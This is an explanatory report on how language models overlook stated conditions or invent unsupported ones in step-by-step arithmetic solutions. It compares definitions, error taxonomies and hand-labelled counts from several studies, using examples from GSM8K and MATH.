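# Overlooked and Invented Conditions in Language Models' Step-by-Step Arithmetic

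## What the two errors are

A mathematical word problem describes a situation in everyday language, gives some quantities and asks for another that follows from them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually solve these problems by writing out intermediate steps and then an answer. They can make many kinds of errors, including miscalculations, but two kinds concern the facts they reason from. Overlooking means leaving out a fact that the problem states and the answer depends on. Hallucination means relying on a fact that neither the problem nor common knowledge supplies. Either error usually produces a wrong number, and readers can rarely tell from the number alone which one occurred.

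### Word problems, written steps and answer keys

*RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on finding and correcting factual errors in models' solutions, divides a word problem into several conditions, each a single fact or constraint, and a question. In one problem from its appendix, Mary received 18 new potted plants yesterday. Each of the 40 window ledges at her home already has 2 plants, and tomorrow she will give away 1 plant from every ledge. The question is how many plants she will have left. The ledges hold 40 × 2 = 80 plants, the new ones bring the total to 98, and giving away 40 leaves 58.

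Researchers call the steps that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a model receives as input. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the worked answer finds the 6 new balls, then adds them to the 5. Another problem describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the answer, but when the example included steps, it subtracted, added and got the correct answer, 9.

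The written steps show both errors, whereas a bare "40" for Mary's plants would give a reader little to go on. But Wei and colleagues cautioned that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question. Saying that a solution "uses" a condition therefore describes the written text, not necessarily the model's internal computation.

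Many of the problems in this research come from two collections, GSM8K and MATH. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school problems written by people, roughly 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Many MATH problems have no story, such as one that asks for the product of the real parts of an equation's two solutions, but they still have conditions.

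Both collections come with an answer key, and graders normally compare only the model's final answer with the key. In MATH, the answer is in a marked box at the end of the solution, and a program checks for an exact match after allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence of dataset, answer key and grading as the standard in machine learning. It takes little effort, and nobody has to read the steps.

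Cobbe and colleagues noted that when only the final answer is scored, some solutions with flawed reasoning pass as correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model of that period, had answered GSM8K problems correctly, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) write in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that most tests of logical reasoning still score only the answer, which can inflate a model's results.

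The best models now score very high on both collections. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH. Marro and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on it by December 2024, and they estimate that it took about three years for a model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) to pass 90% on GSM8K. Even models with near-perfect scores still make some errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that mistakes in the answer keys of popular benchmarks were hiding some of the models' remaining failures. After they revised examples from fifteen benchmarks, leading models of early 2025 still got some elementary word problems wrong. The ChatGPT that Xue and colleagues tested in 2023 was much weaker, solving about 79% of the GSM8K problems they sampled without worked examples to follow.

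### The definitions, in words and in symbols

A required condition is one whose removal or change would alter the correct answer or leave it undetermined. Mary's problem has four: the 18 new plants, the 40 ledges, the 2 plants on each ledge, and the 1 plant from each ledge that she gives away. Without the 18 new plants, the correct answer would drop to 40. Without the number of plants per ledge, the problem would have no determinate answer. The nursery is not a required condition, because the answer would be 58 wherever Mary bought the plants, so a solution that leaves it out does not make an error.

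Overlooking, then, is failing to use a required condition that the problem states. Hallucination is relying on a premise that follows neither from the problem nor from ordinary background knowledge. Four letters make this more exact:

- C is the set of conditions that the problem states.
- R is the set of required conditions, so R ⊆ C.
- K is background knowledge.
- U is the set of premises on which the solution relies.

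An overlooked condition is a member *r* of R that the solution does not use. A hallucinated condition is a member *u* of U that C and K together do not entail (C ∪ K ⊭ *u*), so *u* could be false even if everything in C and K were true.

U contains only the claims that a solution takes as given, not the results it derives. If a solution multiplies 40 by 2 and gets 90, the 90 is an arithmetic error and does not belong to U.

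K is needed because correct solutions constantly use facts that are not stated in the problem. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies for 16 people to share. The model solution multiplies 8 dozen by 12 and divides by 16 to get 6 cookies each, but the number 12 is not in the problem. Without K, that solution would count as hallucinating. K must also include the unstated convention of word problems that nothing relevant happens beyond what is described. Mary's problem doesn't include the fact that her plants will survive until tomorrow, and 58 is the right answer only if the reader assumes they will.

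"Use" is the loosest of the three. A solution that opens with "Mary has 98 plants" has used the 18 without stating it. The derivation is missing a step but not a condition, so a checker who searches the solution for the numeral 18 would get this case wrong.

ChatGPT's actual solution to Mary's problem overlooks a condition but invents none. ChatGPT multiplied 2 by 40 to get 80 plants, multiplied 1 by 40 to get the 40 that she gives away, subtracted, and answered 40. All its premises come from the problem, so every member of U passes. The 18 new plants belong to R, but ChatGPT never counted them. A faultless solver would give the same answer if the problem left out the delivery from the nursery.

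In a hypothetical variant that shows only hallucination, the solution adds 18 to 80, subtracts 40, supposes that 5 of the plants wilted, and answers 53. It uses all four required conditions, but the wilting is not in C, and nothing in K implies it.

| Solution to Mary's problem | Required condition left out | Premise without support | Answer | Final-answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | none | 58 | right |
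| ChatGPT's, 2023 | the 18 new plants | none | 40 | wrong |
| Made-up variant | none | 5 plants wilted | 53 | wrong |

A final-answer grader marks both 40 and 53 wrong because neither equals 58, so its result doesn't distinguish the two errors. It can also miss both errors when they occur together. In another hypothetical case, a solution omits the 18 plants from the nursery and adds a neighbor who brings 18 of her own. The total is still 58, so the grader marks it right.

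The two errors need different repairs. Correcting the answer 40 means rereading the problem, finding the 18 and working it in, while correcting 53 only means deleting the wilting, and the rest of the solution can stand. A checker finds an overlooked condition by going through the problem to see whether the solution uses each required condition, and a hallucinated one by going through the solution to see what supports each premise. Xue and colleagues detect both errors by having a model rebuild the problem from its own solution and comparing the result with the original. They then send the model a different correction for each error, pointing out either the real conditions it ignored or the wrong conditions it used.

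### Where the terms come from

The names grew out of lists that researchers made while reading wrong solutions. Early in 2022, Wei and colleagues sorted LaMDA's failures on GSM8K into minor slips, such as "one reasoning step missing", and major errors of understanding or coherence. Later that year, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on the Minerva models, included labels for misunderstood questions and for "hallucinated math objects", meaning concepts or symbols that a model had made up with no basis in the problem. Neither list had an entry for solutions that leave out a condition stated in the problem.

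Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller list in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. They observed that existing work looked mainly at how well models did on the end task. They read model-generated explanations and identified nine types of error: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic.

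They define a hallucination as information that the problem does not provide and that is irrelevant or wrong. In their example, a basketball team eats at a steakhouse, two players order vegetarian meals, and the model counts those meals as containing 2 ounces of meat. This error fits the definition by C and K exactly.

The "missing step" error in *ROSCOE* is a poorer match for overlooking a condition. It covers reasoning that lacks something needed to reach the correct answer. In the example, a farm has 10 two-legged and 15 four-legged animals, and the question is how many pairs of legs there are. The model counts single legs and gets 80 instead of 40 pairs. It has left out a division by two, which is a step in the solution rather than a fact about the farm. *ROSCOE* does address overlooking in its scores, though not in its list of errors. One score falls when the reasoning has missed information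 given in the problem, and another measures, among other things, whether the model has misinterpreted the problem.

Xue and colleagues, citing Golovneva and colleagues for the observation that models are prone to these tendencies, named three failures in arithmetic: condition overlooking, condition hallucination and question misinterpretation. They group all three under "factual inconsistency". Misinterpretation means using something that is in the problem but giving it the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, a mailman must give 4 pieces of junk mail to each house, with 12 houses in a block and 81 blocks. The question is how many pieces he should give each block, and the answer is 48. ChatGPT invented no quantity and missed none that mattered, but it answered a different question by working out the total for all the blocks, 3,888.

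Other work uses "hallucination" more broadly, even when it studies the same kind of written reasoning. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) apply the term to the internal validity of a single step. They had a language model, GPT-5 Mini, label each step in isolation as correct, partial or hallucinated. A step can fail this test without an invented premise, and ChatGPT's steps about Mary's plants would probably all pass it, since 2 × 40 is 80, 1 × 40 is 40, and 80 − 40 is 40.

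## Why one mistake can fit both labels

In the example of Mary's plants, one wrong solution leaves out 18 plants and another invents 5 that wilted, so each makes only one of the two errors. Many real mistakes fit both labels, because the two errors are defined separately and a solution can make both or neither. Anyone who must give each wrong solution a single label has to choose when both apply, and published examples show researchers choosing differently for very similar mistakes.

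### Replacing one condition with another

A wooden bridge can carry at most 5,000 pounds. A truck carrying identical 15-pound boxes is about to cross it. The driver and the empty truck together weigh 3,755 pounds. How many boxes can the truck carry? The limit leaves 1,245 pounds for boxes, so the answer is 1,245 ÷ 15 = 83. In 2023 ChatGPT assumed that each box weighed 16 pounds, "15 pounds for the contents and 1 pound for the box", and answered 77.

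Xue and colleagues give this solution as an example of hallucination, and it counts as one because neither the problem nor background knowledge supports 16 pounds. It also counts as overlooking, because ChatGPT's division does not use the required condition that a whole box weighs 15 pounds. The stated condition, *r*, and the assumed one, *u*, cannot both be true of the same boxes, so substituting *u* for *r* leaves *r* out of the calculation.

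ChatGPT's solution still includes the number 15, as the weight of the contents, so a checker who only searched for the number would conclude that ChatGPT had kept the condition. One could also call the mistake a misinterpretation, because ChatGPT applied the stated number to the wrong thing and then added a pound it had invented.

Xue and colleagues give the opposite label to a mistake of the same form. In their example, Tobias buys shoes for $95 and has $15 in change. His money comes from three months of allowance at $5 a month, mowing 4 lawns at $15 each and shoveling driveways at $7 each. How many driveways did he shovel? If the number is *x*, then 15 + 60 + 7*x* − 95 = 15, and *x* = 5. ChatGPT set the same left-hand side equal to 0, got about 2.85 driveways and rounded up to 3.

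Xue and colleagues call this overlooking because the change is missing. But the equation needs an amount on its right-hand side, and the one ChatGPT wrote is false. It replaced $15 with $0, just as it had replaced 15 pounds with 16. The labels may differ because 16 looks made up while 0 looks like a gap, but both solutions fail both tests.

Two date problems in the same paper are even more alike. In one, a meeting has moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and ChatGPT takes October 16 as today's date. In the other, it was September 1, 2021 a week ago, and ChatGPT takes September 1 as today's date. Both solutions ignore the words showing that the date isn't today's, and both rely on a false date for today. In the paper, the meeting problem is an example of overlooking and the September problem is an example of hallucination.

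Xue and colleagues' detection method can record both errors for a single mistake. They note that when a condition of the original problem has no counterpart in the version rebuilt from the solution, the model has either overlooked it or hallucinated a different one in its place. In one problem, ChatGPT did both. Lana has 72 nickels and puts them into stacks of 8, but ChatGPT used stacks of 5, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents, and answered 14 instead of 9. The method reported the stacks of 8 as an ignored condition and the stacks of 5 as a wrong one.

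### Contradicting the problem and adding to it

Not every hallucination replaces a condition in the problem. *FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024), a paper on process reward models (models trained to score each step of a solution), uses a helpful distinction from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. A reader can check intrinsic hallucinations against the problem or the model's own earlier text, but can check extrinsic ones only against an outside source. In the paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination, someone has 5 apples and gives 2 to a friend, but the model writes that the person gave away 3.

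A premise *u* about the problem is an intrinsic hallucination if the stated conditions *C* rule it out (C ⊨ ¬*u*), and an extrinsic one if they neither establish it nor rule it out. This comparison must leave out the convention that nothing relevant happens beyond what the problem describes, because under that convention every invented event would be a contradiction.

If a premise contradicts a required condition and replaces it in the calculation, the solution must also have overlooked that condition. This happens in the apples, boxes and nickels examples. An extrinsic hallucination, however, can leave every stated condition in place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a matched pair of examples in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. To build their EIC-Math dataset, they had GPT-4 insert errors of nine known types into correct solutions, and they wrote examples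 for GPT-4 to imitate.

In the problem behind both examples, Tony goes to a store 4 miles away. He walks there on Sunday at 2 miles per hour and runs on Tuesday and Thursday at 10 miles per hour. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, so the average is 56 minutes. To create a hallucination, the researchers add 20 minutes of road congestion on Tuesday to the solution, which raises the average to about 62.7 minutes. The solution still uses the distance, both speeds and all three days, so it fails only the test for invented conditions.

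For what they call a context value error, they substitute 20 for Tony's running speed of 10 in one step. The two runs then take 12 minutes each, and the average falls to 48 minutes. The altered solution still includes the correct step, 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 hours, but follows it with 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 hours. The stated speed therefore appears in the text but doesn't affect the answer. In the sense relevant here, a solution "uses" a condition only if its answer depends on it.

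Li, Luo and Du apply their two terms more widely than this. They count a contradiction between two of the model's own steps as intrinsic, even if it involves none of the problem's conditions. They class a miscalculation, such as 2 × (4 + 3) = 16, as extrinsic because checking it takes a calculator or another outside tool. Under this report's definitions, a miscalculation is not a hallucination.

### Omissions that imply an assumption

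The $0 in Tobias's equation makes it harder to separate overlooked conditions from invented ones. If writing 0 counts as inventing a condition, then perhaps leaving out Mary's 18 plants does too, since the answer 40 is right only if she received none. By the same argument, every overlooked quantity would also be a hallucination, because leaving out a number that the solution should have added has the same effect as assuming 0, and leaving out one that it should have multiplied by has the same effect as assuming 1.

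One way to keep the two labels separate is to count a premise as invented only if the solution writes it down. Tobias's case is then a substitution, because ChatGPT wrote a zero for his change, while Mary's is only an overlooked condition, because ChatGPT never wrote that there were no new plants. The rule classifies only the text, since a chain of thought is not necessarily evidence about the computation behind it.

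A drawback of the rule is that the label can depend on wording. If ChatGPT had written 15 + 60 + 7*x* = 95 for Tobias, no zero would have appeared, but the mistake and the answer would have been the same. Another of Xue and colleagues' examples is borderline. John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 miles per hour and turns around. In the next 4 hours he spends 2 hours in standstill traffic, half an hour at 30 miles per hour and the rest at 80. He has covered 135 miles of the 180 back, so he is 45 miles from home. ChatGPT added all the distances and answered 315. It never wrote that John kept driving away from home, but the addition makes sense only if he did. Xue and colleagues call this overlooking, which is correct under the written-premise rule.

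Some omissions do not imply a false assumption, even an unstated one. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, September 2026), a study of wrong answers from Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, describes one. A friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in either twelves or thirteens leaves 1 over. What is the smallest number of eggs the friend could have?

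The number of eggs minus 1 must be a multiple of both 12 and 13, so it is a multiple of 156. The candidates above 1 are 157, 313, 469 and so on, and the smallest that is at least 200 is 313. Llama answered 157. It could reach this answer without replacing 200 with another minimum, and its work on the remainders is correct for the friend's eggs. Unlike leaving out a quantity, which changes a calculation, leaving out a limit only lets in candidates that the limit would have excluded, so limits give some of the clearest cases of overlooking.

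### Misread conditions

Misinterpretation is a third label that can fit the same mistake. In one problem, Danny finds 71 bottle caps and 24 wrappers at a park. His collection now holds 28 caps and 16 wrappers, and the question is how many more caps than wrappers he has. The answer is 28 − 16 = 12. ChatGPT added the finds to the collection, getting 99 caps and 40 wrappers, and answered 59.

Xue and colleagues call this hallucination. The label fits because ChatGPT assumed, without support, that the 28 and the 16 do not include what Danny found at the park. Overlooking also fits, because the solution does not use the stated fact that these are the numbers he has *now*. Misinterpretation fits too if ChatGPT took the current totals for earlier ones.

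ChatGPT said it would work out how many items Danny had before he went to the park, which would require subtraction, but it added and described the results as what he has now. A reader could fairly call that a logical error too. Four labels could arguably apply to this solution of three short calculations, and choosing between them depends on why ChatGPT added, which the solution doesn't include.

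Other misreadings are easier to locate. Rose picks 3 flowers with 5 petals each, 4 with 6 petals, 5 with 4 petals and 6 with 7 petals, then drops "1 of each". Losing one flower of each kind leaves 79 petals, but ChatGPT removed one petal from every flower and answered 83. Xue and colleagues list this as hallucination, though ChatGPT misread a specific phrase, "1 of each".

In another problem, Kelly has 22 Nintendo games and must buy enough to have 140 left. She needs to buy 118, but ChatGPT took 140 as the number of *additional* games she wanted. Xue and colleagues' automatic method reported a wrong condition, meaning a hallucination, but in the feedback they wrote by hand for the same solution, they told ChatGPT that it had misunderstood the problem.

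A solution that misreads a condition normally fails both tests, because it doesn't use the condition as intended and relies on a version that the problem doesn't support. The misreading can be treated as a substitution in which the replacement comes from the problem's own words. Rose's lost petals have such a source in the text, unlike Lana's stacks of 5. A workable rule is to use "misinterpretation" when the solution has plainly misread a particular phrase, and to record the failed tests as well.

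A model that misreads the *question* can get the answer wrong without failing either test. ChatGPT did this when it worked out the mail for all 81 blocks instead of one. It used the required facts correctly and invented nothing.

### Deciding what counts as support

The test for hallucination depends on background knowledge, and it is not always clear what that includes. ChatGPT's extra pound in the bridge problem is somewhat plausible because real boxes weigh something, but the premise is still unsupported. Background knowledge does not establish that a box weighs one pound, and it gives no reason to exclude the box's own weight from the stated 15 pounds per box.

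False background facts are also hard to classify. One of the errors that Li, Wang and colleagues planted converts Tony's 2 hours into 100 minutes, as if an hour had 50 minutes. They call this a unit conversion error and keep it separate from hallucination. Under the definition used here, it is a hallucination, because the solution relies on a premise that neither the problem nor background knowledge supports. The solution doesn't overlook a condition, because it omits nothing that the problem states. Li, Luo and Du would also call the error a hallucination, since their "factual inconsistency" category includes errors such as treating a mile as 1.5 kilometers.

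Golovneva and colleagues built an allowance for legitimate background knowledge into one of the scores in *ROSCOE*. Let *a*ᵢ be the similarity between step *i* of a solution and the closest sentence of the problem, and let *b*ᵢ be its similarity to the steps of a correct reference solution, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The hallucination score is

1 − maxᵢ (1 − *a*ᵢ)(1 − *b*ᵢ),

and a low score signals a hallucination. A step brings the score down only if it is far from the problem *and* far from the reference. Suppose that a step converting dozens into single cookies has *a* = 0.5, because the problem doesn't mention the number 12, but *b* = 0.95, because the reference solution does the same conversion. Its product is only 0.025. An invented step with 0.5 on both measures has a product of 0.25, ten times as large.

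The score implements the definition imperfectly in two ways. It measures resemblance rather than support, so it could miss the difference between "each box weighs 16 pounds" and "each box weighs 15 pounds". It also relies on one reference solution to determine which knowledge is acceptable, so it could penalize a valid method that draws on other facts.

### Deciding what counts as required

It is also hard to decide when a solution has overlooked a condition, because good solutions leave out irrelevant information. The 71 bottle caps and 24 wrappers that Danny found do not affect what he has now, and ChatGPT went wrong by using them. In another of Xue and colleagues' examples, a cave is 1,218 feet deep and some travelers are at 849 feet, moving at a speed of 17. The question is how much farther they have to go. ChatGPT correctly found 369 feet, but then divided by the speed and answered with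 a time of 22 units. A checker who expects a solution to use every number in the problem would accept both wrong solutions and reject the correct ones.

Some conditions don't affect the answer with the numbers given, but would with different numbers. Suppose the truck in the bridge problem has room for at most 100 boxes. The weight limit already restricts it to 83, so removing the space limit would not change the answer. But if there were room for only 50 boxes, the answer would be 50. The space limit is therefore a required condition, because the definition covers changes as well as removals. A solution that never considers it has overlooked a condition, even though its answer is correct. The number of bottle caps Danny found is not a required condition, since the answer is 12 whether he found 71 or 700.

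Both tests fail when a problem contradicts itself. One problem describes a series called "crazy silly school", which has 11 books and 17 movies. In the problem, you have read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies, and the question is how many more movies you have watched than books you have read. The expected answer is 21 − 7 = 14, although the series has only 17 movies. ChatGPT's response identified the conflict, treated some of the 21 as repeat viewings, and gave 17 − 7 = 10.

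Xue and colleagues call the repeat viewings a hallucination, and they tell ChatGPT in their handwritten feedback to disregard the size of the series. Yet repeat viewings are the most natural way to make the story possible. ChatGPT's use of the idea is more doubtful, because it left the stated 21 out of the final subtraction.

The formal definition doesn't work for contradictory problems. In classical logic, contradictory statements entail every statement, so if C and K contradict each other, C ∪ K entails any premise, and no premise could count as hallucinated. The idea of a required condition also fails, because it depends on whether removing the condition changes the correct answer, and a contradictory problem has no single correct answer. A grader has to fix the problem first or fall back on the answer key.

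Danny's problem is a milder case. If nothing happened beyond what the text describes, a boy who found 71 bottle caps should have at least 71, not 28. Treating 28 as the number he had before going to the park removes the conflict, which may be why ChatGPT misread the badly written problem that way.

### How published lists divide the same mistakes

Researchers' lists of error types divide the same mistakes differently. Golovneva and colleagues separate hallucination from "factuality" errors, in which information about an object does not match the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues draw almost the same line between context value errors and hallucinations. Li, Luo and Du call all six of their error types hallucinations: inconsistency with the context, inconsistency with earlier steps, inconsistency with instructions, calculation error, factual inconsistency, and fabrication. Yoshida and colleagues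 have separate classes for ignoring, introducing and misinterpreting conditions, and they allow a solution to belong to more than one class.

Xue and colleagues assigned the labels for the plants and the boxes in the table below. The other entries follow from the published definitions.

| Source of the list | Mary's 18 new plants left out | Boxes of 16 pounds instead of 15 | Five wilted plants added |
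|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | overlooking | hallucination | hallucination |
| Golovneva and colleagues | missing step | factuality or hallucination | hallucination |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | missing step | context value error | hallucination |
| Li, Luo and Du | no clear match | context inconsistency | fabrication |
| Yoshida and colleagues | ignoring conditions | ignoring, introducing or misinterpreting conditions | introducing conditions |

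The lists have mostly the same label for the wilted plants, though the name in *FG-PRM* is more specific. For the boxes, no two of the five lists offer the same choice of labels. Two studies could report different amounts of hallucination for identical solutions just because one of them puts wrong values in a separate category.

Omitting the plants doesn't clearly fit any of the types in *FG-PRM*. The nearest is "instruction inconsistency", which Li, Luo and Du say can include ignoring explicit constraints in a problem. However, their examples are a solution that gives 0.25 when the user wanted a fraction and one that finds the area of a circle instead of its radius. Both solutions give something other than what the user requested, without leaving out a fact from the story.

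### A missing step is not a missing condition

Two of the lists put the omitted plants under "missing step", but that category also covers a different kind of gap. In Li, Wang and colleagues' model example, Tony's solution no longer converts Sunday's 2 hours into minutes. It adds 2 + 24 + 24 to get 50 and reports an average of 16.6. The solution still uses the distance, the speeds and the days. It leaves out the background knowledge that an hour has 60 minutes, so it lacks a step without overlooking a condition.

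The same researchers' instructions for planting a missing step can also produce solutions that truly overlook a condition. GPT-4 deletes one step and connects the remaining ones. If the deleted step used the result of just one earlier step, later steps use that earlier result in place of the deleted step's result. If the deleted step came first and combined several numbers from the problem, later steps use only the largest of those numbers.

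Applying these instructions to the problem about Mary's plants reproduces ChatGPT's error. With the step that adds the new plants deleted, the solution subtracts directly from the 80 plants on the ledges and gets 80 − 40 = 40. It ignores the 18 new plants, but the dataset would label the error "missing step". A detector's results on this category therefore cover both solutions that omit a stated fact and solutions that omit only a piece of working.

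A solution can also leave out a condition without skipping a step. ChatGPT's solution for Tobias adds up his allowance, his earnings from lawns and his earnings from driveways, subtracts the price of the shoes, sets up an equation and solves it. A correct solution would have the same steps with a 15 in place of the 0, so someone looking for a gap in the derivation would not find one.

### Whether to merge the labels

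Some researchers avoid the boundary by treating omissions as hallucinations. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (May 2026) do this for optimization modeling, in which a language model translates a description of a planning problem into mathematical formulas and then into solver code. They define a hallucination as a mismatch between the description, the formulas and the code, and they check both the elements the description calls for and those the model wrote. Their definition includes "omission-type failures", so leaving out a constraint counts as a hallucination, as does weakening "exactly two" to "at most two".

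An omission can count as an error even when the solver's result is right. Leaving out a limit, such as a truck's capacity of 100 boxes, may not change the result for one set of numbers, but it makes the formulas wrong as a description of the task. This matters more in planning than in a school exercise, because a company may rerun the same code with other data.

The best argument for merging the two labels is that, in all these cases, the solution no longer describes the situation in the problem. The same mistake can often be described as either a missing fact or an invented one, as with Tobias's $0, so making graders choose adds disagreement without adding knowledge. Xue and colleagues group the errors under "factual inconsistency".

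The remedies overlap as well. In Xue and colleagues' method, the message that a model has used a wrong condition also lists the real conditions, with an instruction to consider all of them. In Kelly's case, ChatGPT reached the correct answer of 118 after either the message about a wrong condition or the handwritten one about a misunderstanding. Yoshida and colleagues classify introduced and misinterpreted conditions as separate errors, but their prompt for preventing errors covers both with a single question about unstated assumptions.

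The best argument for separate labels is that some cases fail only one test. The errors with Mary's missing plants and the friend's 200 eggs put no false premise in the text, while the error with Tony's traffic jam leaves every stated condition in use. A checker who looks for support for each written claim can catch the traffic jam but may miss the other two errors, and one who ticks off the problem's conditions has the opposite problem. If a study merges the labels, readers can't tell which of these checks it tested.

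In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du train six models, one for each type of hallucination, to score every step of a solution, and they add up the logarithms of the scores. An omitted condition has no step of its own, so it adds no term to the sum. It can lower the total only if one of the models gives a low score to a step that is present, such as 80 − 40 = 40, whose arithmetic is correct. A reader who takes "hallucination" in the broad sense used in *OptArgus* could easily overestimate what such a detector covers.

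The argument for separate labels is stronger if one mistake can receive both. Two yes-or-no marks, one for each test, can record a substitution without forcing it into either category. Researchers can calculate a combined total from these marks later, but they can't recover the marks from a total. Yoshida and colleagues come close to this approach by using several labels per solution. Xue and colleagues instead sorted each wrong solution they counted into one category, so their total for overlooking leaves out any substitution they recorded as hallucination.

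## Counts from solutions labelled by hand

Two groups of researchers read models' wrong solutions, labelled the errors, and counted overlooked and invented conditions separately. The more common error differed between the two studies. Xue and colleagues found about five hallucinations for every overlooked condition among ChatGPT's failures in 2023. Yoshida and colleagues found about five ignored conditions for every three invented ones among failures of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

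### The two counts

Xue and colleagues took 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and sorted them by hand into four categories. The largest, with 55 problems, covered all remaining errors, such as those in computation or logic. They tested ChatGPT on seven datasets but don't say, in describing the count, which of these the 100 problems came from. The datasets differ a lot. SVAMP problems mostly need a single calculation, while AQuA has multiple-choice algebra problems, of which ChatGPT solved only about 51%.

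Yoshida and colleagues ran Llama on the 5,000 test problems of MATH and studied 583 that it got wrong. They left out problems where the model ran out of space before answering, and answers that a program had marked wrong only because of their form, such as 1 − √2 instead of −√2 + 1. Starting from broad categories in earlier research, they grouped similar errors until they had 21 classes.

| Error | ChatGPT, 2023 (100 failures) | Llama-3.3-70B, published 2026 (583 failures) |
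|---|---|---|
| Stated condition ignored | 6 (6%) | 53 (9.1%) |
| Condition invented | 31 (31%) | 31 (5.3%) |
| Condition misinterpreted | no separate category | 27 (4.6%) |
| Question misinterpreted | 8 (8%) | no separate class |
| Everything else | 55 (55%) | 523 labels in 18 other classes |

The share of ignored conditions is similar in the two studies. Most of the reversal comes from invented conditions, which fall from 31% of the failures in one study to about 5% in the other.

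Llama's most common error was using a theorem that didn't apply (77 solutions), followed by misreading figures, tables and graphs (69) and calculating incorrectly (61). Faulty logical implications came fourth (57), with ignored conditions just behind in fifth.

Yoshida and colleagues illustrate an ignored condition with the egg problem, for which Llama answered 157 instead of 313. Under the heading "Understand the problem", Llama's solution first restates both packing conditions but omits the minimum of 200. When the researchers added an instruction to pay particular attention to the reasoning, Llama produced exactly the same output.

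### Why the ratio reverses

Overlooking accounts for 6 of the 37 cases of overlooking or hallucination in Xue and colleagues' count (16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 31%) and 53 of the 84 in Yoshida and colleagues' (63%, with an interval of about 52% to 73%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The types of error may depend on the model. *Scheherazade* (2024), a test that links several word problems into one, included a hand analysis of errors by two OpenAI models. All the sampled GPT-4o errors were misunderstandings of the text, while o1-preview made a wider range of errors. One suggested reason is that a model that misreads a problem may not get far enough to make other mistakes. But this comparison doesn't separate ignored conditions from invented ones. Yoshida and colleagues later tested two more models, Qwen3-32B and gemma-2-27b-it,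 but only counted their wrong answers, without classifying them.

The problems could matter too. Almost half of Llama's 583 failures (282) were on the hardest of MATH's five levels, and only 14 were on the easiest. Competition problems often include limits, such as "at least 200" or "positive integers", which a solver can forget without affecting any calculation. Word problems about shopping or flowers consist mostly of quantities, and a solver who gets one wrong usually writes another in its place. This could produce more overlooking on MATH and more hallucination on word problems. Testing this would require counts of each error at each level, but Yoshida and colleagues give separate totals for level and error class. The two studies also used different models and different problems, so their data can't separate these explanations.

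Another difference may be the prompt. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) examined 180 GSM8K problems that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct got wrong after seeing a worked example. One of its four error categories covers information the model carried over from the example into the new problem. A number carried over this way is an invented condition with a traceable source, and this error can't occur when the prompt has no examples. Yoshida and colleagues used no examples. Xue and colleagues ran ChatGPT both with and without them, and don't say which runs the 100 failures came from.

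The number of labels allowed per solution probably matters little for the MATH counts. Yoshida and colleagues allowed several, but their class totals add up to only 634 labels for 583 solutions, so at most 51 solutions have more than one. If they had kept one label per solution, ignored conditions would have dropped below invented ones only if at least 23 of the 51 discarded labels were for ignored conditions. Ignored conditions make up about 8% of all labels, so we would expect them to account for about four of the discarded ones.

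How the studies classify substitutions and misread conditions matters much more. Xue and colleagues have a category for misread questions but none for misread conditions, and they count cases such as Rose's petals and Danny's bottle caps as hallucination. Applying the same rule to Llama's failures adds 27 misinterpreted conditions and 5 misreadings of ranges, quantities and comparisons to the 31 invented conditions, for a total of 63. This is more than the 53 ignored conditions, unless many solutions have two of these labels. Many of the 69 misreadings of figures and tables presumably also replaced a stated fact with a wrong one, and including all of them would raise the total to 132.

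Other reclassifications would raise the count of overlooked conditions. In 38 solutions, Llama derived several candidate answers and chose the wrong one. If the chosen answer broke a stated condition, for example by being negative when the problem asked for a positive number, the solution overlooked that condition.

Xue and colleagues' count is just as sensitive. If each solution received a separate mark for each error, a substitution would add one to both totals, so overlooking would be more common exactly when more solutions only overlook a condition than only invent one. At most 6 solutions in their data only overlook a condition, so overlooking could be more common only if at least 26 of the 31 hallucinations were substitutions.

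That proportion is high but plausible. ChatGPT's solutions about the 16-pound boxes, the September date, Danny's caps and Rose's petals all fail both tests, and Xue and colleagues describe all four as hallucinations. However, researchers don't choose illustrations at random, so these may not be typical.

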